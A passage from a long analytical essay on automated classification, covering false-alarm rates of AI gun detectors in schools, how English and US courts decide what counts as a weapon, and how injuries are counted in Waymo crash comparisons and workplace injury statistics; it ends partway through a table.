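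Alaimo was judging whether it was reasonable to send the police, given the picture. That is a fair way to assess an analyst, but anyone measuring accuracy has to check whether there was a gun in the hallway. By that standard, both the software and the analyst were wrong. If a company counts an alert as correct whenever the object looked enough like a gun, its false alarm rate will seem low even if its software often mistakes clarinets for guns.

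### How many alarms are right?

ZeroEyes has released little public data on its accuracy, according to TechSpot, so any calculation has to use invented figures. Suppose one object in ten million is a gun, and the software flags 95% of guns and one in 100,000 harmless objects. This would be a very good detector, with a false positive rate 5,000 times lower than that of the invented weapon detector that produced 90 correct alarms out of 5,085.

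Ten million objects would include one gun, which produces 0.95 correct alarms on average, and the harmless objects would produce about 100 false ones. The share of alarms that are right is:

0.95 / (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

Now add an analyst who passes on 98% of the guns and 2% of the harmless objects. If the analyst's errors are independent of the software's, the figures improve considerably:

| Stage, per ten million objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share that are right |
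|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Software and analyst | 0.93 | 2 | 32% |

The analyst removes 98 of the 100 false alarms and rarely dismisses a real gun. Even so, about two out of three alerts that reach the school are wrong.

Baltimore County's experience seems worse. The inspector found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. So for every 10,000 objects the software flagged, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four required a call to the police.

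In their lawsuit, the students take this to mean that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this goes beyond what the inspector found, because some alerts were for replicas or for objects that deserved a closer look. A safety official who recognises a toy pistol may cancel an alert that the company counts as a success. The inspector's figures show what people decided to do about the alerts. To calculate error rates from them, somebody would have to establish what each object was, and those rates still wouldn't account for guns that produced no alert.

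According to the lawsuit, the software gave the object in Allen's hand a 90% probability of being a gun. If such scores were accurate in schools, nine out of ten objects with that score would be guns. Since so few alerts needed the police, either scores of 90% were very unusual or the software was badly overconfident. If the developers had set the scores using pictures in which guns were common, that would easily explain overconfidence, because a score that is right for those pictures is far too high for a school, where guns are rare.

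### A reviewer who sees the same resemblance

The 32% figure assumed that an object that fools the software is no more likely than any other harmless object to fool the analyst. The clarinet casts doubt on this. It was long and dark, and a person in camouflage was holding it like a rifle, so software and an analyst that both look for the shape and posture of a gunman could make the same mistake. Multiplying their error rates is therefore as risky as it was for successive photographs of one pedestrian.

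Suppose that ten of the software's 100 false alarms are objects that also look like guns to people. The analyst passes on half of these and 2% of the other 90, so 6.8 false alarms reach the school instead of two. The share of alerts that are right falls from 32% to 12%. An employer would not discover this by testing the analyst on ordinary pictures of umbrellas and phones, so the test has to use images that the software has already flagged.

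The analyst also knows, before looking at the image, that the software has detected a gun. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told the Post that a reviewer in this position, knowing that seconds may be critical, will "err on the side of saying it's a weapon". This would make the analyst's errors even more like the software's. One way to measure the effect would be to mix flagged and unflagged images and hide from the analysts which are which.

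Sending more doubtful images to the police may also be a deliberate policy. Alaimo said that school officials and police chiefs want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt". This preference can be put into numbers. Let p be the probability that the object is a gun, F the harm of a needless police response, and M the harm of failing to respond to a real gun. It makes sense to send the police if:

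p / (1 − p) > F / M

Someone who sends the police when the probability of a real gun is only 1% must think that failing to respond to a real gun is at least 99 times as bad as sending the police for nothing. At 32%, they need only think it is about twice as bad. A classifier cannot supply this ratio. A ratio of 99 may well be right when one calm officer looks into a corridor, but it is less obviously right when a false alarm puts four teenagers on their knees at gunpoint.

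Another option between calling the police and doing nothing is to take a second look. The Florida dispatchers recognised from the image they already had that the suspected rifle might be an instrument.

### People under time pressure

People also mistake harmless objects for guns. In *Prejudice and Perception* (2001), the psychologist Keith Payne briefly showed participants a Black or a White face, followed by a picture of a gun or a hand tool, and asked them which object they had seen. In the first experiment, participants recognised guns faster after a Black face than after a White one. In the second, they had to answer within about half a second, and they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face.

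In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Joshua Correll and colleagues found a similar pattern using a simple video game. Men appeared holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or a wallet, and players had to decide whether to shoot. When they had very little time, players were more likely to shoot an unarmed man if he was Black. In a sample from the general public, Black and White players showed about the same bias.

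Training seems to help. When Correll and his colleagues had police officers play the game for *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), the officers were faster and more accurate than members of the public. Race still affected how quickly the officers responded, but only the public needed less evidence to shoot a Black man than a White one.

Reviewers who rarely see a real gun may instead miss one when it appears. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects, in a task modelled on baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If an analyst's sensitivity fell similarly, from 98% to 70%, the software and analyst together would catch about 67% of visible guns, down from the 93% calculated earlier.

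Marlow expects reviewers to approve too many images, while Wolfe's experiment suggests that they may dismiss too many. The stronger tendency probably depends on the job. An analyst who has one image and is told to report any doubt is under different pressure from a school official who has cancelled hundreds of alerts. None of these experiments used alerts from a gun detector, and analysts can look at an image for longer than half a second, so the laboratory error rates do not apply directly.

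The experiments are relevant to the dispute about race at Kenwood. The inspector concluded that the software showed no bias because it looks at moving objects and does not consider race or gender. This is weak evidence of no bias, since a detector that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes about some people than others, for example if a dark object stands out less against dark skin. Testing for bias would require comparing false alarm rates for different groups of students.

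Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have called the police if the boys had been White. Auditing the software could not settle this, because the principal and the police made their decisions after the alert. The experiments can't establish what happened in this case either, but they make his question reasonable.

### What anyone has measured

Undark reports that there appear to be no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapons detectors work, in schools or elsewhere. A team at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil went through about 10,500 papers for a 2024 review and found only 13 on using computer vision to detect weapons in schools and other public places. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, thinks the algorithms work well scientifically but says nobody yet knows how successful they are in the real world.

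Most available figures are counts of successes. ZeroEyes reports detecting more than 1,000 fake and real guns, and *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms. Those six finds are evidence that such a system can work, but a buyer also needs to know how many guns it missed and how many harmless objects it flagged. The Florida district, which pays $250,000 for its subscription, would not tell reporters how many alerts had proved genuine.

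Better figures would not be very hard to get. Guns are too rare in schools to measure sensitivity by waiting for them, so testers would have to carry realistic guns past the cameras after hours, at various distances and in different light. If the software detected all 100 guns in such a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Ordinary school days provide plenty of data on false alarms. A tester who logged 300,000 harmless objects without a false alarm could be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in 100,000. Both calculations assume independent trials, so 100 walks past the same camera would not count as 100 separate tests.

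Hempfield Area High School was one of several Pennsylvania schools that agreed to help train Wi-AI, a gun detector from a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University. The school turned the detector off after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

### Evolv and the Federal Trade Commission

A second kind of detector looks for hidden weapons. Evolv, a company in Massachusetts, makes walk-through scanners that use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to assess the material, size and shape of objects in bags and under clothing. The scanners use AI to distinguish weapons from keys and phones. The company told Undark that its scanners check 850,000 people a day in more than 1,500 school buildings.

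In 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through an Evolv scanner and later attacked a classmate with it, according to police. The US Federal Trade Commission cited the case in November 2024 when it accused Evolv of deceptive advertising about how reliably its scanners detect weapons. Under a settlement, Evolv may not make unsupported claims about its products and had to let schools cancel their contracts. The Utica district replaced the scanners at the high school with ordinary metal detectors.

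The settlement was about which claims Evolv could support with evidence. It did not set a minimum accuracy for weapon detectors. The scanners do find some weapons. In one case, police arrested a student after a scan led to a loaded gun in his backpack.

New York City's police tried Evolv scanners in subway stations in the summer of 2024. They reported 2,749 scans, which produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. About 4% of scans ended in a false alarm. If all 12 knives count as weapons, 9% of the 130 alarms were correct, but excluding pocketknives would lower that figure. The trial could not measure how well the scanners detect guns, because the police did not know whether anyone had carried a gun through.

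### Layers of protection

Omnilert describes its software as one part of a "layered approach", and Evolv says that schools should not rely on any single technology. Antioch's district made the same point after the shooting, citing its secure entrances, shatter-resistant window film, school police officers and safety drills.

The argument is sound when the layers fail in different circumstances. A metal detector at the door can find a pistol that a jacket hides from cameras, and a camera may detect someone carrying a rifle in through a side entrance. Antioch had no metal detectors, and critics of the district's security believe detectors would probably have found the gun. A second camera system would have added little if it covered the same places as the first.

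It also matters how a school combines the layers. If police come only when both the software and a reviewer think there is a gun, false alarms fall and a few more real guns slip through. If any one of several people can call them, the opposite happens. Baltimore County had designed the first arrangement, but by sending every alert to fifteen people, it had partly created the second. Suppose that each of the fifteen has a 1% chance of overlooking a cancellation and calling for help, independently of the others. (This number is invented.) The chance that at least one of them does so is:

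1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%

Extra layers cost money that a school could spend on something else. Max Schachter, whose son Alex died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, argues in the newsletter of Safe Schools for Alex that a camera can help only in the last few seconds of a process that may have been visible for months. He advises school boards considering a detector to ask for a written account of when it fails, its false positive rate in a real school, and what else the money could pay for, such as counsellors.

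He also wants to know what happens to a student when the detector raises an alarm. When a walk-through metal detector beeps, a member of staff checks the person for weapons. Metal detectors raise false alarms too, over keys and belt buckles, but these usually cause only a short delay at the door.

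## What counts as a weapon in law

Judges have disagreed for decades about what counts as a weapon, even when nobody disputed what had happened. They have more evidence than the software behind a school's cameras, because they can handle the object, hear witnesses and replay the video. Their disagreement suggests that looking at an object is not enough to tell whether it is a weapon.

### Made, adapted or intended

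In England and Wales, the *Prevention of Crime Act 1953* makes it a crime to have an offensive weapon in a public place without lawful authority or a reasonable excuse. Under the Act, an offensive weapon is anything that someone made or adapted for injuring people, or that the carrier intends to use in that way. (The definition depends on the word "injury", whose own meaning has widened.)

In *R v Simpson* (1983), a case quoted in the Court of Appeal's *R v Vasili* (2011), Lord Lane divided this definition into three categories:

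- things made for injuring people, such as a bayonet or a handgun
- things adapted for it, such as a bottle that someone has deliberately broken
- things neither made nor adapted for it, which the carrier intends to use that way

In *Regina v Williamson*, a 1977 appeal, the judges said a weapon in the last category "could be any object that one can think of". An object's category depends on its intended purpose rather than its ability to cause injury. A carving knife may be sharper than a dagger, but it belongs in the last category because its maker intended it for cutting meat.

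*Offensive weapons*, a textbook chapter by Ormerod and Laird (2021), explains that the category also affects what each side has to prove. If the article was made or adapted to cause injury, the prosecution only has to prove that the defendant had it in public, and the defendant then has to prove an excuse. For anything else, the prosecution has to prove that the defendant intended to injure someone.

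### A flick knife, a comb and a screwdriver

A flick knife has a blade that springs out at the press of a button. In Simpson's case, the judges held that every flick knife is made for causing injury. An attacker can hide it in a hand or pocket and open it with almost no warning, so they thought the design "betray[s] the purpose". The jury doesn't have to ask what the particular manufacturer intended, because the question is what such knives are generally for. A machine that could reliably recognise flick knives could therefore apply this part of the law.

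A weapon by design may still be hard to recognise. Temis Vasili's flick knife was also a working cigarette lighter, about five inches long with the blade out. Her lawyer argued that an object made for two purposes could not be a weapon by design, but the Court of Appeal held that a flick knife still counts as one when it is also a lighter. With the blade closed, a security camera would probably have shown only the lighter.

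Suppose someone has filed the handle of a metal comb to a point. A close photograph would show the point but not why it is there. Some hairdressers' combs have a pointed handle for parting hair. It is also unclear whether the reason for altering an object matters in law. In Ormerod and Laird's view, a milk bottle broken by accident is not "adapted" for causing injury, even if it is just as jagged as one broken for a fight. If they are right, two identical bottles can fall into different categories.

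A screwdriver is a weapon only if its carrier intends to injure someone with it. Intending to frighten someone isn't enough, but planning to stab a person "if he starts anything" is. Ormerod and Laird imagine someone who carries a household knife from Berkshire to Cornwall, intending to use it on someone there if the need arises. The knife is an offensive weapon on the way to Cornwall, but it may not be one on the way home if the owner no longer expects to use it. The same would apply to a screwdriver, and nobody could tell from a scan of it which journey it was on.

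| Object | What a camera could show | What a scanner could show | What a text record could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flick knife | A knife if it is open, perhaps a lighter if it is closed | A blade and spring, in a good X-ray image | A shop's description of how it opens |
| Sharpened comb | The point, from close up | The outline, if the comb is metal | A message about why the owner sharpened it |
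| Screwdriver | A screwdriver, and sometimes behaviour that suggests a plan | A screwdriver | A threat, or a booking for a repair job |

Even after correctly identifying an object as a weapon, a court has to consider whether the carrier had a reasonable excuse. Ormerod and Laird report that a male stripper had a reasonable excuse for carrying a truncheon as part of his uniform, but club security guards who called their truncheons "part of the uniform" did not.

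### A crutch on video

The Court of Appeal case *R v Kalinga* (2026) is a useful test of what video can settle, because good-quality CCTV recorded the whole incident. At about four in the morning, Anthony Kalinga was arguing in a Bournemouth street with an acquaintance who used crutches. The acquaintance swung one crutch at him, and a passer-by handed Kalinga the other. Within a second or two, Kalinga hit the man with it. The man fell, and Kalinga kept hitting him until passers-by stepped in.

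A jury convicted Kalinga of assault and of having an offensive weapon, but in September 2026 the appeal judges quashed the weapon conviction. He had obviously used the crutch as a weapon in the everyday sense. But the 1953 Act is about carrying weapons, so the prosecution had to show that he had the crutch and meant to injure someone with it before the occasion for using it arose. He had picked it up, formed the intention and attacked in almost the same moment.

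Video can sometimes show that a person intended to use an object as a weapon before they did so. In *R v Tucker* (2016), a man left a house with a cricket bat, walked about 30 metres to a street fight and hit someone. According to the judgment on the legal database BAILII, the trial judge thought the footage left little doubt that he already meant to use the bat when he came out of the door. His intention could be seen before the attack because he had to walk to the fight.

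The courts once had a simpler rule. In 1958, they considered the case of a boy who had threatened an elderly cinema caretaker with a sheath knife. Mr Justice Donovan thought a court need only "look and see" how the boy used the knife to know why he had it. In the 1960s, other judges reasoned the same way and upheld the conviction of a man who had picked up a stone in the street and thrown it.

Lord Widgery rejected this approach in 1975, in the case of a carpenter who got into a fight at Blackfriars Underground station, took a hammer from his bag and immediately hit a man on the head. Widgery reasoned that if using an object proved an earlier intention to use it, everyone who committed an assault with an object in public would be guilty of a second crime. Assault was already a crime, and Parliament had passed the Act to stop people going about armed.

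### A box of gun parts

The US Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) concerned objects that nobody could yet fire. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun makers and dealers to hold licences, check buyers' backgrounds, keep records and mark guns with serial numbers. The Act covers any "weapon (including a starter gun)" that fires, is designed to fire or "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile with an explosive. It also covers a gun's "frame or receiver", the part that houses the firing mechanism.

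Some companies sold kits for building guns at home and claimed that the Act did not cover them. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these unmarked "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The federal firearms agency, the ATF, adopted a rule in 2022 that brought many kits and unfinished frames under the Act. Manufacturers and hobbyists sued, and a federal appeals court agreed with them that the Act covers no kits, however easy they are to finish. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two.

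Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, took as his example a kit sold under the name "Buy Build Shoot". In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit before turned it into a working pistol in 21 minutes with common tools. Gorsuch gave three reasons for calling the unbuilt kit a weapon:

1. "Weapon" is an artifact noun, a word for a thing that people make. Such words usually depend on what the thing is for, and people use them for unfinished things whose function is obvious. A writer calls a manuscript "my novel", and someone who has just been to IKEA calls a box of boards "my table".
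2. The Act includes starter guns, which fire blanks at races. It treats them as weapons even before anyone has converted them to fire bullets.
3. If Congress had wanted to cover only working guns, it would not have added guns that someone can readily convert.

He also used the starter gun to decide what counts as "readily". A person with no special knowledge can convert one in under an hour, and the kit takes no more time or skill.

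By this reasoning, function counts for more than appearance. Gorsuch noted that the Act covers novelty guns that look like umbrellas, but not industrial tools or toy guns, even those that use an explosive to fire something.

Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, argued that nobody can fight with a kit until they have built it. He thought the way friends talk about furniture was a poor guide to a statute, because Congress is supposed to write more precisely. He read the mention of starter guns as a deliberate exception, not as evidence that the statute covers other unfinished objects. He also argued that a starter gun or a dismantled rifle normally has a working frame, while the kits do not. A 1938 law had covered "any part or parts" of a gun, but Congress dropped those words in 1968.

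Thomas has a point about starter guns, since a legislator might write "including" either to give a typical example or to add something "weapon" would otherwise leave out. But his reading does less to explain why the Act also mentions conversion.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent was mostly about procedure. The challengers had argued that the rule was invalid as a whole, and the majority held that they must lose if the rule was valid for even some products. Alito wasn't sure this was the right test. He agreed that the rule could cover two products the majority discussed, the Buy Build Shoot kit and a nearly finished frame.

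The majority needed only a few clear examples, so it left the difficult products for later. Gorsuch compared them to a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time and eventually stops being a heap. A kit can likewise be too incomplete to be a weapon, but he did not say at what point.

The majority also did not decide whether the ATF may consider tools, instructions and jigs, which are guides that hold a part in place for drilling. Thomas's dissent includes pictures of two unfinished receivers that differ only in that one comes with a jig and drill bits. Under the ATF's rule, he wrote, the extra items turn that piece of metal into a firearm. Software could easily learn to detect the jig, but that would not help decide whether the jig should matter.

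### Cases that nobody planned for

When Congress passed the Act in 1968, the equipment for making a reliable gun at home was far too expensive for most people, so nobody had much reason to decide whether a box of parts was a weapon. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann had described this kind of gap in his 1945 paper "Verifiability" and called it "open texture". A word can work well for everything people have met so far and still have no settled application to something new. One of his examples is an animal that looks like an ordinary cat and then grows to a gigantic size. Our past use of "cat" doesn't settle whether it is one.

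Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because we hesitate over ordinary piles of sand, but we could remove that hesitation by agreeing that a heap needs 1,000 grains. We use "cat" without hesitation in daily life, yet its open texture remains however many rules we add, because we can't foresee every case.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law with a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly keeps out cars, but it is less clear whether it keeps out roller skates or a child's electric car. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, asked about a working army truck that local patriots want to set up in the park as a war memorial. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that such cases arise because people who write rules can't foresee every situation, which also leaves their aims incomplete. The town may not have considered whether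 it values quiet in the park more than children's fun until a child turns up with an electric car and somebody has to choose.

A classifier will still score the toy electric car. A score of 0.7 for "vehicle" may be a good measure of how much the toy resembles the vehicles in the classifier's training data, but it doesn't establish that the town would rather have quiet.

### Facts, boundaries and purposes

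Judges can disagree about whether an object is a weapon because they lack facts. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Offensive Weapons, Knives, Bladed and Pointed Articles*, gives the example of a "stealth knife", a banned type that metal detectors can't readily find. If the owner says the knife has metal screws and would set off a detector, a police officer can check. Whether a man with a screwdriver meant to stab someone is also a question of fact, although much harder to answer. Better cameras, scanners and phone records can help establish such facts.

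In other cases, the facts are clear but the boundary is vague. When someone picks up an object and then attacks with it, English courts ask whether the two acts were separate enough for the intention to have come before the attack. A judge in 2001 called this "a matter of fact and degree". The timer on the Bournemouth video showed that Kalinga waited a second or two, but it couldn't show how long a wait would have made him guilty. Likewise, timing more people as they assemble gun kits would give a more precise figure than 21 minutes without establishing how many minutes are too many.

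People can also agree on the facts and disagree about the rule's purpose. In the cinema case, Lord Goddard feared that letting the boy off for carrying the knife would make convictions under the Act almost impossible. Widgery, in the hammer case 17 years later, thought that the Act had a narrower purpose and that the law of assault could deal with the rest.

More data can supply the missing facts, but it can only inform the other two decisions. For example, legislators could learn how many crimes involve kits that take under an hour to build, but they would still have to decide how much inconvenience to hobbyists was worth accepting to prevent those crimes.

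Once people have made such a choice, they can apply it by measuring. A separate English law bans carrying bladed or pointed articles in public without a good reason, but exempts folding pocket knives with a cutting edge of up to three inches. People can use a ruler to settle most arguments about whether a pocket knife is too long. Parliament removed the vagueness by choosing a limit, which it could not have found by measuring knives.

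### The case for letting a machine decide

People who would trust a classifier with these questions can point out that courts are not very reliable either. In Kalinga's case, the prosecutors, the trial judge and the jury all got a rule wrong that had been settled since 1975. The CPS tells prosecutors to add a separate possession charge "wherever possible" when someone uses a weapon in another crime, but the Court of Appeal thought the one against Kalinga should never have been brought.

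Some rulings are also hard to reconcile. According to the government's *Knives and offensive weapons information*, the courts have held that a butter knife with no cutting edge and no point is a bladed article, but a screwdriver is not.

Much of weapons law also relies on lists and physical descriptions that a machine could match. The law now defines a flick knife by how its blade opens, and a corrosive substance by whether it can burn human skin. According to doc.surf's *offensive weapon*, another list bans "disguised knives", which have a hidden blade and look like an everyday object such as a comb or lipstick. A scanner might be better than a person at finding these. The rule closest to "do not give a child a weapon" is mostly a list too. The CPS describes an offence of selling a knife, axe or razor blade to anyone under 18, whatever the child intends to do with it.

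Most cases may also be simple. The *Inspection of the CPSs approach to knife crime* (2026) counted around sixteen knife offences and found that most prosecutions between April 2024 and July 2025 were for simple possession. Many of these probably involved an ordinary knife and no difficult question about what it was, though the defendant's reason for carrying it could still be in dispute.

For the harder cases, engineers could train a classifier on past rulings. It would probably do well on objects like those courts have already considered. According to a law report in The Independent, judges extended the ruling on flick knives to butterfly knives because the two are so similar. A classifier could have made the same comparison.

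The training labels would need checking because accounts of the same case can differ, and a classifier would learn different things from each. In *Crown Prosecution Service v Christof*, police found a man wearing a belt whose buckle came off and could serve as a knuckleduster. Ormerod and Laird report that the High Court held the belt to be an offensive weapon. According to a summary of the case, the High Court sent it back because the first judge had decided it without examining the belt, and that judge could have concluded that the belt was not a weapon by design.

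### Predicting a ruling and making one

Suppose the labels are clean and the classifier predicts 99% of rulings correctly. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that he used "the law" to mean predictions of what the courts will do. On that view, predicting rulings this well would seem to amount to knowing the law as well as anyone could.

Holmes's view suits a lawyer advising a client. A plumber who wants to know whether to leave a butterfly knife at home needs a forecast, and a classifier might give a better one than a solicitor. But as Hart objected, a judge deciding the case can't be looking for a forecast of their own decision, and the judge needs reasons for deciding one way or the other.

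In the case of the carpenter's hammer, a program trained on the rulings of the 1960s would have predicted a conviction, because it would have learned to treat using an object to injure someone as proof of an earlier intention. Widgery could have agreed that this was the trend and still concluded that the earlier judges had read the Act too widely. If courts had adopted the program's predictions as rulings, it would then have been trained on those rulings, and the mistake would have become harder to find with every case.

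The authority to decide a legal question doesn't depend only on being right. In *R v Manjinder Singh Dhindsa* (2005), a trial judge ruled that a ring worn across several fingers was an offensive weapon. The appeal judges held that the question belonged to the jury. The trial judge may have correctly predicted what the jury would decide, but that gave the judge no right to decide it for them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made a similar point in the American case. Alito had described the majority's decision as covering only kits that were almost complete, and she answered that lower courts must follow the Court's own ruling rather than a dissenter's account of it.

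Parliament could pass a law under which an object is a weapon if an approved scanner labels it as one, just as it has made blade length decisive for pocket knives. Unlike a ruler, which measures the length that Parliament chose, the scanner would respond to whatever features it happened to learn in training. If it labelled an umbrella a weapon, the umbrella would be one in law, and its owner could not argue in court that the scanner had made a mistake.

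## Counting injuries in crash and workplace records

A court has to get each case right, but a statistician who needs only a total can tolerate mistakes in single records, because missed injuries and false reports of injury partly cancel out. If they don't balance, the statistician can still correct the total if someone has measured how often each mistake happens. In the United States, safety claims for driverless cars and official statistics on workplace injuries both depend on counts of this kind.

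### Who decides that someone is injured

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Human drivers would have had 3.77 per million miles over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 82% lower. These rates amount to about 182 injury crashes for Waymo's cars and about 1,023 for human drivers.

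These rates come from different kinds of record. Crash researchers use at least four, and a different person decides in each:

| Record | Who decides | What counts as an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Police report | An officer at the scene | Anything from "possible injury" to death, on a five-step scale that starts at "no apparent injury" |
| Company report to the regulator | The company | Any injury that someone alleges, from minor to fatal |
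| Abbreviated Injury Scale | A trained coder with medical records | Each wound separately, from 1 (minor) to 6 (almost always fatal) |
| Insurance claim | The claimant and the insurer | Bodily harm for which someone wants money |

Waymo uses police reports for human drivers and counts every crash with at least one recorded injury. For its own cars, it uses the reports that companies with automated vehicles must file with NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

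Police officers are not doctors, and they can see a bleeding scalp more easily than a damaged spleen. In 2003, the researcher Charles Farmer compared police injury codes with crash investigators' findings. About half of the drivers whom police had coded as having incapacitating injuries had minor injuries at most. For its "serious injury or worse" category, Waymo therefore requests the police reports on its own crashes and uses the officers' codes for both its cars and the human drivers it compares them with. The codes may often be wrong, but the errors are more likely to be similar for both groups. On this measure, Waymo's cars were in about three crashes, compared with an expected 58.

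Waymo (2025) describes some borderline cases in the release notes for its data. It at first left out crashes whose reports listed injury severity as "Unknown". In October 2024, it began reading the narratives of these crashes and counting those in which someone had reported an injury, which added four crashes from earlier releases. It also reconsidered a crash in which a man fell off a minibike and the empty bike then tumbled into the path of a Waymo car. The original report listed "No Injuries Reported" because the collision with the car had not hurt him. Waymo now counts the crash because police databases include an injury at any point in the sequence.

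### Crashes that police never hear about

NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. If so, dividing the police-recorded rate by 0.68 gives the full rate. Waymo makes this correction for human drivers but not for its own cars, because it has to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82% lower.

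The 32% is a national estimate from several sources, including insurance data and a telephone survey. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities and that the estimate's margin of error is hard to calculate. Airbag deployments provide a useful check. Without any correction for under-reporting, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. Whether an airbag went off is much less a matter of opinion than whether someone's neck hurts. But airbag deployments are a poor measure of harm to pedestrians and cyclists, whom a car can injure badly without setting one off.

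Waymo also adjusts for location. Its taxis spend more time than the average driver in dense areas, where crashes are more common, so it gives those areas more weight in the human rate. In data up to July 2024, this raised the human injury rate by 29%. If the adjustment is still that large, removing both it and the under-reporting correction would reduce Waymo's advantage to about 66%. That comparison would be unfair because the streets differ, but it shows how much the headline figure depends on the two corrections.

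Crash rates also depend on whether an analyst counts crashes or the vehicles in them. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in one crash per 100 miles. Waymo records how often its own cars are in crashes, so the right comparison is the rate per driver. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting each human crash only once would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is. Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

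### What outside researchers found

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) present a comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. To account for under-reporting, they read the narratives of crashes involving driverless vehicles and kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police.

According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million miles. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. The overall figure varied widely by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Part of the gap between the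 two San Francisco figures probably comes from Californian police records, which according to Waymo miss many crashes that only damage property and so make the human rate for all crashes look lower than it is.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported two limitations of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars were not using freeways during the study period, and 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Waymo's cars also often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash.

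*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measures the effect of empty cars across all operators of driverless vehicles. Among fairly serious crashes between 2021 and 2024, someone was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving a human-driven one. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion, its advantage would fall from 82% to roughly 72%. This estimate is rough because trips with passengers may differ from empty trips in route and time of day.

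Whether to make this adjustment depends on the question. A city that wants fewer people in hospital has no reason to discount a crash because the taxi was empty, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human driver should discount it, since the passenger will be in the car.

Insurance claims, like the crash reports, show fewer injuries for Waymo than for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insuring driverless cars, cites an earlier comparison in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Waymo has an advantage under each of these definitions of injury, though the size of the advantage varies.

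IIHS researchers warn that reading narratives by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. Jang used a language model to code the narratives of more than 2,400 crashes. In at least 18 of 241 injury crashes, the narrative did not mention the injury that the company had recorded elsewhere in the same report. The companies write the narratives, and the model's coding tended to reflect their point of view. The automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, according to the recorded points of contact, but the model identified only seven of them.

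### Machine coding of workplace injuries

American employers recorded 2.4 million workplace injuries and illnesses in private industry in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). The bureau gets its data from a survey of some 230,000 workplaces. Employers decide under federal rules whether there was an injury, and the bureau's software classifies the injuries they report.

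Under the main criteria on the handbook page for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, an employer has to record a work-related case if the worker loses consciousness, misses days of work, has to change or restrict their duties, or needs medical treatment beyond first aid. If a worker cuts a finger on a machine and is back at work the next day, the employer has to record the case if he needed stitches but not if a plaster was enough. The totals also depend on how each employer understands the rules, and the bureau has long studied why the survey misses cases.

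For a sample of the more serious cases, employers write short answers to questions such as "What happened?" One nurse was helping a patient into a wheelchair when the patient slipped, and the nurse strained her lower back trying to catch her. The bureau assigns each account up to six codes, for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury (a strain), the part of the body (the lower back), the event (overexertion in catching), the source (the patient) and sometimes a secondary source.

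Until 2014, people assigned all these codes. The bureau then trained a program on cases that its staff had already coded. The program estimates a probability for every possible code and assigns the most likely one if its probability exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, a person assigns the code.

Measure, in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, explains how to choose the threshold. The bureau's researchers tried each possible value, combining the program's codes above it with human codes below it, and compared the results with a reference standard to find the value that gave the best codes overall. A good threshold can be surprisingly low. If people code a kind of case correctly only half the time, it makes sense to accept a program's code with a 60% chance of being right.

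### Machines against coders

To create the reference standard, the bureau took 1,000 cases from 2011 and hid their original codes. Three experts in different regions coded each case separately, and reviewers in the national office settled any disagreements. Measure (2017), in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, compared the results with the original human codes and with those of a neural network:

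| Code | Human process correct | Neural network correct |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 78.6% |
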